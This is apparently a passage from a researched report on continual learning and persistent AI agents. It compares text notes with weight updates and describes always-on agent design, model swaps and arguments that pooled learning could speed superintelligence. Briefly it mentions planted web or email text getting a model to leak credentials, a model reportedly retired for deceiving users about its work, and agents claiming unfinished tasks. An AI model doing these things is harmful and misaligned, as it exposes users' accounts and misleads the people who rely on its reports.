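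Small experiments can understate or overstate how well a method would work in a larger model. A larger model has more room to store new facts without disturbing old ones, and its better slow weights might produce more useful keys and values. But it also has more abilities to lose, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Leading models can also do a lot already with a long context and good notes, so a new kind of memory would have to beat a much stronger alternative than it did in these tests.

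Keeping separate weights for every user is another obstacle. This is manageable for CLAM's 7 MB adapter or a small Titans memory, but much harder if a design changes a large share of the feed-forward weights, as Hope's chain can.

None of these papers reports that a leading commercial model uses its design. In January 2026, Transformer described the weights of leading models as frozen after release. In June, Behrouz and colleagues called language models largely static once deployed. Companies publish little about how their best models work, so a company may be using fast weights without having said so.

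## Do agents with memory improve with experience, and are notes enough?

On Monday the programmer's assistant needed ten trial queries to answer a question about the invoicing database. By Friday it needed three. Its notes may have helped, but Friday's questions may also have been easier, and the same model might have needed only three without notes. To find out whether the notes helped, a researcher has to run the agent through the same questions twice, once keeping its memory and once wiping it before each question.

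Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference the gain. For task t it is

gₜ = rₜ(kept) − rₜ(wiped)

where r is the score. Anything that makes a task easy or hard for that agent affects both scores and cancels out. To compare agents, they divide the average gain by the most the agent could have gained. If an agent averages 40 out of 100 with its memory wiped and 55 with it kept, it has captured 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. A high score alone shows little, since an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting better at any of them, as Lorica (2026) points out in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*.

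A single figure for improvement can obscure different effects. The assistant may answer the question about overdue invoices faster when it comes back with a different month, which is a gain on a repeated task. A week of invoicing may also make it faster on a payroll database it has never seen, which means its experience has transferred. Or its invoicing habits may make it misread payroll tables it used to read correctly, which means it has lost an old skill.

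Text notes have helped agents improve at tasks they repeat and do better on new ones. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent from the Allen Institute for AI that had frozen weights and kept text notes while it worked through simulated science experiments. On repeated trials it beat Reflexion, an earlier note-writing agent, by 23 points. Its notes also raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks.

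Whether a test detects learning depends on its tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared sequences built so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee such overlap. The memory designs tested performed similarly on the ordinary sequences and differed more clearly on those designed for reuse. An agent that shows no gain on an ordinary sequence may have had nothing to reuse.

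### The whole history against a notebook

Continual Learning Bench covers six kinds of work, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, which makes some of what the agent has learned false.

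The table gives the gain as a percentage of the possible gain, averaged over all six kinds of work. "Full history" means the agent keeps everything in its context. "Notepad" means the model maintains its own notes. ACE is a system that updates a playbook of lessons after each task.

| System | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
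| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | $14.30 |

All these agents learned something, but even the best captured only a quarter of the possible gain. Keeping the full history beat the notepad and ACE, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched it. The results therefore only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. Several other differences are uncertain because the margins of error range from about 3 to 9 points.

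The test also favors using the full history, because each sequence has only tens of tasks and most of the record can stay in context. A year of an agent's work would be hundreds of times longer than any current context window, so a person or a program would have to select which parts to include.

Asawa and colleagues looked separately at the first task after conditions changed, when an agent has only its older knowledge to go on, and at the tasks that followed. Sonnet with the notepad did best on the first task, while Claude Code and agents with the full history adapted faster afterwards. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback that the answers were wrong.

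One remedy is to check a note before storing it. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), the process that writes the notes can query the live system. Compared with notes based only on the agent's past sessions, this raised the average score from 20.0 to 22.6 and cut the average number of queries from 5.6 to 4.7 on database tasks with a migration. In one example, an agent with no memory used seven queries and failed, an agent with ordinary notes used nine and succeeded, and an agent with checked notes needed two.

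### Anthropic's 413 files

In November 2026 Anthropic published *The components of agent memory*, a set of experiments on knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps as text. In one experiment, several models played Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, recorded battles, items and characters indiscriminately. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files and one of the game's eight badges, and it was spending much of its effort searching notes that were often out of date. Claude Fable 5 stored plans, strategies and rules it had tested, and won four badges. Sources differ on whether it kept nine files (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*) or ten (Lorica). Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game.

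This comparison can't show how much the notes contributed, because Fable 5 would probably play much better than Sonnet 3.7 even without notes. It does show that the newer model was far better at choosing what to write down.

Anthropic also used the database task from Continual Learning Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded guesses in its notes about why its answers had been wrong, but did not check them. 杨 reports that Claude Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole cycle, with files that held verified rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gained significantly from memory. Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest learner in Asawa and colleagues' table, so the results in that table come from models that did not yet test what they wrote.

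More explicit instructions can make up for part of the difference. According to Lorica, they raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one experiment. But stronger models often did better with broad goals, and an instruction to record only failures reduced the benefit of memory.

A wrong note can also keep a capable player stuck. While playing a game, Claude once recorded a building's location incorrectly, trusted the note in later sessions, and kept falling into the same traps and walking in circles. Dreaming, the review of old sessions between tasks, checked the note against the original log and corrected it. Claude then got through that part of the game.

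Others doubt that this review is worthwhile. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, reports that with strong models, dreaming added nothing over letting the agent search its own event logs. Kumar writes for Hatchery, which offers agent software. The two findings are compatible if a strong model can find the building's true location by searching its logs, even when nobody has rewritten the note. On software tasks, theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found no benefit even from searching old sessions when the agent had other sources of context. That result deserves some weight because theahura's company had built a product on the opposite assumption. It may not extend beyond software, where the code and its documentation already record much of what the agent worked out in earlier sessions.

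### Puzzles that come back

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates repeated tasks from new ones more cleanly than the other tests do. Each task is a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The agent can ask for a worked example or submit an answer, after which it learns only whether the answer is right. It loses one point for each example or wrong answer, and the full 16 for a puzzle it never solves. Each of the 25 rules comes up eight times, always with a new grid and often after a long gap, so the agent can't reuse old answers but gains a lot from storing the rule.

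After these 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze everything and give the agent 100 new puzzles based on the 25 rules and 100 based on rules it has never met. They report how much of the cost memory saves:

saving = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory kept) / cost with memory wiped

The two main models were Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion weights, and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. Both ran in prime-agent, a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory). For comparison, one simple program stored every worked example the model had paid for and showed it again for free. Another stored a tested Python program for each rule. The table gives the saving in percent.

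| Learner | Rules it had met | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own notes | −1 | −1 |
| Qwen, stored examples | 37 | −1 |
| Qwen, stored programs | 65 | 3 |
| Qwen, weights trained by GLM | 57 | 29 |
| GLM, its own notes | 25 | 0 |
| GLM, stored examples | 44 | −2 |
| GLM, stored programs | 81 | 5 |
| GLM, notes with expert guidance | 74 | 7 |

When the models took their own notes, both did worse than the program that replayed examples. GLM had written down a rule for every task, but the one it needed was often not loaded, because prime-agent loaded only six notes at the start of each puzzle and selected them before the task was known. The needed rule was loaded on 40 of the 154 occasions when a task returned.

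Another harness, hermes-agent, had the opposite problem. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) notes that its files reached the model, GPT-6 Luna, on at least 174 of 175 returns at every setting, but they contained general advice and saved nothing. At the lowest effort setting, the agent ran code only 2.7 times per puzzle with its memory on, compared with 15.4 times with it off, so the advice may have displaced work on the puzzle.

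When Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each task, test it, save it and reuse it, the savings on familiar rules rose to 74% for GLM and to between 62% and 72% for three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna. So the agents could learn from experience through text, but somebody had to tell them how to do it. Qwen saved 34%, but only when GLM wrote its notes and both models received the guidance.

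None of this text measurably helped with new rules, although the puzzle generators build all the rules from the same 160 basic operations, which an agent could in principle have collected and reused. Training Qwen's weights did help. Qwen played, GLM wrote the reply it would have given at each point Qwen reached, and the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on GLM's replies. With the adapter, Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the 100 puzzles with new rules, up from 18 without it.

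Some of that improvement came from practice with the harness. The untrained Qwen solved 31 of the same puzzles in a simpler set-up, and 22 to 33 in the harness when it had the expert guidance. But the trained Qwen beat those figures, so it had also become better at the puzzles.

This experiment is the clearest evidence for weights over notes. It shows that weights can carry a general skill that these notes did not, but Qwen did not acquire that skill by itself. It learned from a stronger model that had expert instructions and could already solve the puzzles. The researchers also tried to train Qwen without such a teacher, through its own rewards or on its own improved answers, but did not succeed.

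The models are also small by current standards. Some of prime-agent's own skills failed to load during the runs, which may have lowered its scores. Lenton works at Unify, which builds agent systems but didn't build the harnesses in the test.

### Losing old skills with the weights frozen

Frozen weights rule out catastrophic forgetting in the network, but the agent can still get worse at something it used to do. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gave agents 12 rounds of code repairs from several families of problem. The researchers kept the stored skills the same and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This determined whether a skill that helped one family improved or harmed the agent's overall performance. Their solution lets the agent retrieve a skill only for the family it came from, which prevents interference but also limits transfer.

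Adding tools can have a similar effect. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and specialist agents to a system in stages and retests it on earlier tasks. The weights don't change and the agent carries no experience forward, yet the largest loss on earlier tasks was 34.7%, after the researchers added more specialist agents. A developer can reverse this kind of loss by removing what was added, which is harder to do with an update to the weights.

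### Training a model to use its notes

Continual-ARC compares notes with weights, but a developer can also train the weights to use notes better. Engram, a company that sells AI memory, did this in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). Claude models first wrote notes about a large collection of documents. Engram then trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning to answer questions with access to both the notes and the documents, rewarding it for accuracy and low cost. The notes stayed fixed, and the test questions differed from the training questions.

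Training raised accuracy on three collections by 7 to 20 percentage points, compared with the same model using the same notes before training. The collections were the files of a simulated law firm (about 100 million tokens), the data warehouse of a fictional office-supplies business, and Engram's own workspace. The trained models also beat leading models that had the same notes.

The trained model still beat the untrained version after edits totalling 23 million tokens. If it had mainly memorised the contents of the notes, its advantage should have disappeared as the notes changed. It had apparently learned which notes to open, when to consult the original document, and how to tell whether one document had replaced another.

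Engram, which has an obvious interest in the result, puts the cost of training at 5% to 30% of the cost of building the notes. No agent in the experiment learns from its own work over time, because a different model writes the notes and the training happens in a separate run. But the experiment does show that a model can get much better at using notes, so a poor result with notes may reflect the model more than the limits of text.

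### The case that the weights must change

Patel has been one of the most prominent sceptics about notes. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time and then writes notes for the next student, who has also never played. That student reads the notes, tries to play and adds more. Patel argues that however many students do this, no set of notes would let the last one play well at the first attempt, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

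Patel's saxophone example is persuasive about skills that people can't put into words. But an agent can leave its successor a working program as well as advice, and the successor can run the program without having to learn what it does. An agent asked to play the saxophone might write software to control a robot. It can also restart any number of times from a saved session in which it was already playing well, which a music student can't do. In Continual-ARC, stored programs saved 65% to 81% of the cost of familiar tasks but almost nothing on new ones, so Patel's argument holds up better for new tasks.

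Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, turn a similar intuition into a theorem. Suppose a shop has 100 kinds of discount, and an unwritten rule determines the price when any two of them apply. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. An agent that has stored n of them answers those correctly and gets the others right with a probability of at most a, which depends on how well it can work out the rule from examples in its context. If N is the number of pairs, then

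accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) a

To reach 95% accuracy, the agent needs at least N(0.95 − a)/(1 − a) stored pairs. If a is 60%, that is 4,332 pairs, or about 88% of them. A learner that changes its weights can need far fewer, because the number it needs depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how many pairs there are.

The argument depends on the value of a. At 90%, the agent needs 2,475 stored pairs, and at 95% the theorem requires none. The limit does not apply to a model that works out the rule from a few examples and writes it in a note. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover cases where the context is enough. The theorem also assumes that training reliably finds the right rule, which often doesn't happen in practice. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50 facts, for example, was much better at repeating them than at drawing inferences from them.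 Xu and colleagues have not tested their proposal on a leading model with equal computing power on both sides.

The theorem is therefore most useful for predicting when notes will fail, which is when the model can't infer a rule from examples and nobody has written the rule down. This seems to be what happened with Qwen in Continual-ARC. Newer models that test their own rules should run into this limit less often.

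Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a model with frozen weights could do open-ended science for long. Humans have built whole fields from nothing, each resting on concepts that earlier generations didn't have. He argues that the further a model got from what it learned in training, the more it would have to reconstruct from text each time. The benchmarks here can't settle this. Continual-ARC comes closest, because an agent would have to build its own toolkit to succeed across its 200 puzzles, and small models failed to build one through their notes. But that result is far from showing that a leading model would fail over several years.

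### The case for text

The opposing view is that notes could be enough, without a scientific breakthrough. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context, and longer documentation to open when needed. Suppose it has a window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the other half will last 50 days. By then its developer may have released a better model, which can condense the notes and repeat the process. These numbers are illustrative, but a company with frequent releases wouldn't need to fit the notes from a whole career into one window.

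Letta, a company that develops agents with long-term memory, also expects learned text to outlast any particular model, since text is easy to move and restore. But it expects developers to eventually distil much of that text into weights, mainly for efficiency. Xu and colleagues also want both an outside store for particular facts and occasional updates to the weights for general skills, so the two positions are closer than the argument over "true" memory suggests.

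The measurements support relying on text notes much more for familiar work than for unfamiliar work. On familiar work, notes brought large savings when models had good instructions, and Engram's results suggest that training can make models better at using notes. On unfamiliar work, CLIN's gains of 4 and 13 points show that transfer through text is possible, but Continual-ARC found no measurable transfer. The tasks may explain the difference, since advice such as "heat the substance before measuring it" applies to many science experiments, while a program for one grid puzzle rarely solves another.

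Even good notes also give the agent more to do in each session than a skill in the weights would, because a skill in the weights is available even when the agent doesn't know it needs it. With notes, the agent has to notice that one is relevant, find it, and work out how it applies. The 40 returns out of 154 show how much can go wrong in finding the note alone.

### A difference of degree

In a 2025 reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research questioned whether the gap was a difference in kind. He suggested that people at work mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a lot in response to very little evidence. A model could do something similar through reinforcement learning, using both outside feedback and its own judgement. Current systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example.

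Several results fit this account. Sonnet 4.6 stored unverified guesses and Opus 5 stored tested rules, although both are frozen models that write text files. Notes became more useful when the process that wrote them could check the database. Training Qwen's weights on its experience also improved it when a stronger model judged what Qwen should have done, but not when Qwen had only its own results to learn from.

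Greenblatt's view also explains why comparisons between text and weights give mixed results. A model that misjudges its work will store the mistake in either text or weights. Dennis and colleagues, for example, trained a false statement about Python into an adapter. But a difference of degree can still be large. A person may need one correction to stop making a mistake, while a training run may need thousands of examples, and these experiments don't show how quickly that will change.

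### What forecasters expected

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn details and preferences on the job as well as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. He agreed with much of Patel's reasoning but expected AI to speed up AI research first, so that a discovery that seemed due in 2032 would come years earlier. *AI 2027* described a gradual start, with a company training its model on recent work every week and then every day. A crude version would come in early 2027 and a better one later that year.

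None of those dates had arrived by December 2026, but some of the predicted changes had already happened. By the spring of 2026, Cursor could update its coding model from live use several times a day, which was earlier than the scenario predicted and more often than its daily schedule. But the model learned only habits common to all users from those updates. For individual users, companies had improved the notes. OpenAI and Anthropic both reorganised them between sessions, and newer Claude models were much better at deciding what to keep. In mid-2026, Patel still described agents as limited to writing text files "from session to session".

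Current systems are closer to the part of Patel's forecast about remembering than to the part about learning. Products can already retain many details and preferences, though they still make mistakes when facts change. Learning "as well as a person" is a much higher standard. The best agent in Continual Learning Bench captured a quarter of the possible gain, though the models tested are now several releases old. Testing the forecast would require comparing an agent with a new employee in the same job over several months, which neither that benchmark nor Continual-ARC does.

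## What else does a persistent agent need?

A persistent agent needs both memory and a way to start work without a prompt. By Monday night, the programmer's assistant has moved half of the invoices to new tables. Suppose it remembers every invoice it moved, but acts only when someone types a message. If the programmer is ill for a week, the other half stays where it is. Now suppose that a program that keeps no record of its work does the job instead. Every hour it starts on its own, reads the goal "Move the invoices to the new tables" in a file, and begins again with the first invoice. By Tuesday evening it may have copied the same invoices a dozen times.

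The chat model has no standing aim and nothing to start it. The hourly program has both but keeps no record of its progress. Besides memory, a full persistent agent needs a loop that keeps calling the model, events that start it, tools, a standing aim, a way to judge progress, and a way to recover after an interruption. Running for a long time isn't enough. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* distinguishes a process that runs for days from an agent whose identity outlives any single task, though the two often overlap in practice.

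### What starts the agent

An always-on agent is switched off most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the cycle: an event arrives, the software starts a session, the model does the task with its tools, and the software saves a record of what happened. The agent uses no tokens between runs.

An event can be a timer, a finished background job or a message from another program. In the simplest design, each source calls the agent directly, but two events that arrive together can start competing runs, and a crash can lose an event. Anthropic therefore recommends an inbox. Every source adds its events to a list in a database, and a separate program takes them from there. If the server restarts while a notice about an overdue invoice is waiting, the notice stays on the list.

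A hosted agent, like a chat model, does nothing until an event triggers it. Anthropic runs agents for developers through its Claude Managed Agents service. According to E2B's *Claude Managed Agents*, a new session there does no work until a user message arrives. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) reports that Anthropic added scheduled runs in June 2026.

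OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses a timer to run its model. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the software prompts the model every 30 minutes by default to follow a short checklist in a file. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a code word, which the software deletes so that the user sees nothing.

That makes 48 runs a day, many of which find nothing to do. By default, each run also includes the conversation so far. With a 100,000-token conversation, the day's runs would take in 4.8 million tokens, costing about $38 at Claude Fable 5.2's full input price. Users can limit the runs to certain hours, start each one with an empty context, or give each checklist item its own interval. The software skips a run if no item is due. These details may vary between versions, since InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists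 changes to memory, automations and security.

Falling costs make it more practical to run an agent frequently. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks.

### Tools and passwords

In Claude Managed Agents, the model uses every tool the same way, by supplying a name and an input and receiving text in return. The tool might be a phone or a container, which is an isolated environment where the model can run code. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that Dots have their own cloud computers. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compares Dots to OpenClaw and to Meta's agent Muse.

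An agent that works unattended also needs access to accounts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an early design in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the passwords and access tokens. An attacker could steal them by planting text in a web page or email that got the model to read them out. Anthropic now keeps these credentials outside the container, and a separate program adds them when the model calls an outside service, so the model never handles them.

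### A standing aim, and a way to judge progress

If the invoice job exists only in Monday's conversation, OpenClaw's timer won't normally restart it on Tuesday. The default instruction includes the sentence "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." Someone has to add the job to the checklist or write a standing order. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes such an order as "permanent operating authority" for a defined area of work, with rules for when to act and when to ask a person. In one example, the agent is in charge of compiling and sending a report every Friday.

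This restriction makes sense because an old conversation may contain abandoned ideas as well as unfinished work. Models are also unreliable at acting on an earlier instruction without a reminder. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey, reports that performance on TriggerBench, a test of this ability, falls severely as the context grows. A checklist file avoids the problem by putting the aim in the context at every run. The agent's aims can still change, because it can edit the checklist if the user asks, or on its own if its instructions allow that.

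Under OpenClaw's standing orders, the agent must do the work, verify the result and report both. After three failed attempts, it must hand the problem to a person. According to OpenClaw, agents' most common failure is acknowledging a task without completing it. The suggested checks, such as whether a file exists or a message arrived, would catch a weekly report that the agent never sent, but not one with the wrong totals.

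Letting a model judge its own work is risky. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots use the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's service can evaluate outcomes in a separate step, and its log records the start and end of that step (*Session event stream*). For the invoices, a program could compare the old and new tables without using a model.

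### Picking up after a crash

In Anthropic's early design, the container also held the session's log, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then moved the log and the loop that calls the model out of the container. If the loop crashes, the service starts a new one, which fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the container fails, the model receives an error message and can ask for a new container.

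Other services make a similar distinction. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". An agent keeps its stored data and schedules after a restart but loses variables in working memory and open connections.

The hard case is an action that the agent took but did not record. If the agent pays a supplier and crashes before logging the payment, the log still shows the payment as due after the restart. Ordinary software often handles this by resending an identical request, which the bank can recognise as a repeat. A language model may write the second request slightly differently, and the bank then treats it as a new payment. Ding and colleagues discuss this failure and a proposed remedy, which is to record the effect of each outside action and reuse the record after a restart. But a crash can still come between the payment and the record, so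 the agent should also check with the bank before paying again.

OpenClaw's timer repeats interrupted work too, because the software updates an item's last-run time only after a run finishes. The repetition does no harm when the item is "check for urgent emails".

### Keeping state and giving it up

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents with persistent state, meaning any stored information that can affect what an agent does later. This includes notes, permissions, open tasks and passwords. They call an agent always-on if it keeps an identity across sessions, maintains its own lasting and changeable state, and can use that state in later actions. It doesn't have to run continuously or act without a prompt. A chat assistant with saved memories therefore qualifies, but the hourly program without memory does not. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for agents that also act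 without direct supervision.

The survey found much more work on storing and retrieving state than on controlling or forgetting it. Of the 435 works, 269 dealt with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, but only 72 dealt with authority (who or what permits a stored item to influence an action) and 66 with forgetting. Only 27 offered a way to roll back decisions based on bad state, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

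These are counts of research papers, so they don't show how many products have such controls. The survey is also incomplete, and the coding involved judgement. But Ding and colleagues aimed most of their searches at the neglected subjects, so a neutral sample might well have been more lopsided. The balance is also shifting, as the share of works that covered forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

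Ding and colleagues accept this neglect for disposable state, but argue that agents increasingly keep state with real consequences. A wrong preference can be overwritten, and an assistant with one trusted user may not need elaborate permissions. But if an agent has a standing order to email a report every Friday and the recipient leaves the company, it will keep sending out company figures until someone withdraws the order. Restoring an old copy of the agent's files, which the full backups in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) should make easier, would not bring those emails back.

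### When the model changes and the notes stay

Companies retire models often enough that an agent meant to last for years will have to switch models. This is easy in OpenClaw, because it stores the agent's instructions, personality, name and description of its user in text files and loads them at the start of every session. A user can also choose one model for conversation and another for the half-hourly checks, so the same assistant may run on two models in one day.

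The files can also move to different software. Nous Research, which makes a rival agent called Hermes, offers a tool that copies an OpenClaw agent's personality file and skills, converts its memories into Hermes's format, and carries over the user's rules about which commands the agent may run.

When an agent switches to a new model, its facts, permissions and written tasks survive, but the old model's judgement and habits may not. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and added context resets to the surrounding software to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the habit, so the resets became unnecessary. An agent's notes can become outdated in the same way. For example, the note "Split long jobs into short ones" may help one model but slow down its successor.

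Whether an agent remains the same agent after its model is replaced depends on the definition. Letta defines an agent as weights plus context, so a new model replaces one of its two parts, even though Letta expects the learned text to outlast any model. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* defines an agent as a model with its instructions, tools and skills. Taken literally, this means that changing the model produces a different agent, but changing the agent's notes does not.

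*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) ties identity to a certificate instead. The paper is about robots in places such as hospitals, where auditors need to know that a system is still the one they approved. A file called the manifest holds the agent's fixed commitments, such as its policy version and approved capabilities. A standard function, SHA-256, turns the manifest into a short fingerprint, which serves as the agent's identity.

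Suppose a robot fails three times to grasp a glass cup with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times with 25. A fixed rule condenses these records into one table entry that recommends 25 newtons and points back to the evidence. The robot's planner, the part that chooses actions, can read the table but not change it. The fingerprint doesn't cover the table, so learning cannot alter the fingerprint. In simulations with 1,000 decisions, repeated ten times, the method cut fruitless attempts by about 80% compared with using a simpler estimate of the robot's chances of success.

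The guarantee is sound but narrow. An auditor can use the fingerprint to identify the commitments the robot operates under, but not to predict how the robot will behave. The fingerprint would stay the same even if the table recommended a force that crushed every glass. It can also stay the same when a new model replaces the current planner.

| Definition | New model, same notes | Same model, new notes |
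|---|---|---|
| Letta: weights and context | Agent changes | Agent changes |
| Anthropic: model, instructions, tools, skills | Agent changes | Agent stays the same |
| Qin and colleagues: certificate | Agent stays the same | Agent stays the same |

In practice, most users care whether the agent still does its job, such as delivering a report on Friday, and whether it has gained new permissions. Keeping the same notes doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the same job with the same permissions. If someone copies an agent and its standing orders from OpenClaw to Hermes but leaves the OpenClaw version running, both may send the report.

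Even if an agent keeps its function when its model is changed, that does not settle whether it experiences anything or is a person who survives the change. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes Moltbook, a social network where agents write poems about "substrate-switching" and debate consciousness. These posts show what models write when they are given such files and such a forum. A personality file that says the agent has survived three changes of model could lead almost any model to repeat the claim.

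### Four tests of persistence

Recall is the easiest to test. A tester gives the agent a fact, corrects it a few days later, and asks about it in a new session. Chat products with stored notes often pass, and OpenClaw and Claude agents with a memory store have what they need to pass too.

Continual Learning Bench's comparison of agents with and without memory is an adequate test of learning. Claude Code and Codex passed it with modest gains, but Hermes failed a similar test on recurring puzzles when it wrote its own notes.

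One test of continuity of aim is to start a multi-day job, stop the software halfway, replace the model and give no reminder. The agent should finish the job without repeating completed steps, and should stop if the user cancels the job. A chat product with notes fails because it can describe the job but nothing restarts it. OpenClaw and scheduled Claude agents have the parts needed to pass if someone has written the job down. Their documentation describes these mechanisms but gives no success rate.

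Initiative is harder to test because an agent can do too much as well as too little. A tester could make a supplier's invoice overdue, send a newsletter, and put an error in the payroll, which the agent isn't authorized to change. The agent should deal with the invoice, ignore the newsletter, and report the payroll error without trying to fix it.

In a brief trial by the journalist Casey Newton, a Dot declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped complete an insurance form by finding the lease and checking city websites. Newton was impressed, but these tasks mostly began with a request. OpenClaw passes in the limited sense that it can act without a new message, usually on a schedule and checklist that a person has approved. If the checklist file is missing, the software still runs the model, which then decides whether there is anything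 to do.

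## Could pooling what many copies learn lead quickly to superintelligence?

A persistent agent that learned a job as well as a person does would be about as useful as a good employee. Some people expect much more, because a company can run thousands of copies of an agent and might be able to combine what they all learn, which people can't do with their brains.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual job.) It has four premises:

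1. Copies of an AI system work in different jobs and learn on the job as people do.
2. The developer can merge what the copies learn into one system.
3. The merged system therefore masters almost every job in the economy.
4. It needs no further advance in algorithms to do so.

Patel concludes that such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly". The fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because it applies only once somebody has built an AI that learns on the job as people do. Building one could take a major advance, and Patel gave only even odds of it happening by 2032.

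Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar system on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He imagined releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. When Patel asked whether merging the copies would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever was more cautious. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but said the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. He also said nobody yet knows how to build such a learner, because current models generalise much less reliably than people.

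### Forty years of work a day

If 10,000 copies each work eight hours a day, together they gather 80,000 hours of experience a day. A person who works 250 eight-hour days a year puts in 2,000 hours, so the copies gather 40 human working years of experience every day.

But skill doesn't usually grow in proportion to experience. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel suggested that learning from deployment might follow a power law in the number of copies. As an illustration, suppose that skill rises as experience to the power 0.1. Then 10,000 times the experience raises skill by a factor of

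10,000^0.1 = 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5

If skill is proportional to the number of copies raised to the power of 0.1, pooling what 1,024 copies learn would double it, and pooling what a million copies learn would raise it by a factor of about 4. With an exponent of 0.5, 10,000 copies would raise skill a hundredfold. Nobody has measured the exponent for agents that learn at work, and it probably differs between jobs.

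The exponent limits how far the merged system gets ahead of a single copy, but not how soon it catches up with people. An expert with 20 years in a job has about 40,000 hours of experience. If the copies learned as much per hour as a person, and merging lost nothing, 10,000 of them could learn as much as the expert in half a working day. If they needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, it would take them 500 working days, or about two years.

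Spreading the copies over many jobs slows this down. With 1,000 occupations and ten copies in each, the copies gain 80 hours of experience a day in each occupation. Even copies that learn as efficiently as people would need two years to match experts with 20 years of experience, unless lessons from one occupation help in another. Copies that need 1,000 times as much experience as people would take 2,000 years, or 20 years if there were a million copies in total.

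Greenblatt made a related point in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, or over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A machine that learned as efficiently as the best people, with no more computation than a brain, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. But if learning that efficiently takes far more computation per lesson than a brain uses, the transition might not be fast.

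### Merging the weights of specialists

Developers already merge separately trained specialist models. The simplest method is to average their weights. Such merging gives some evidence about the second premise, though these models learned in training runs rather than on the job.

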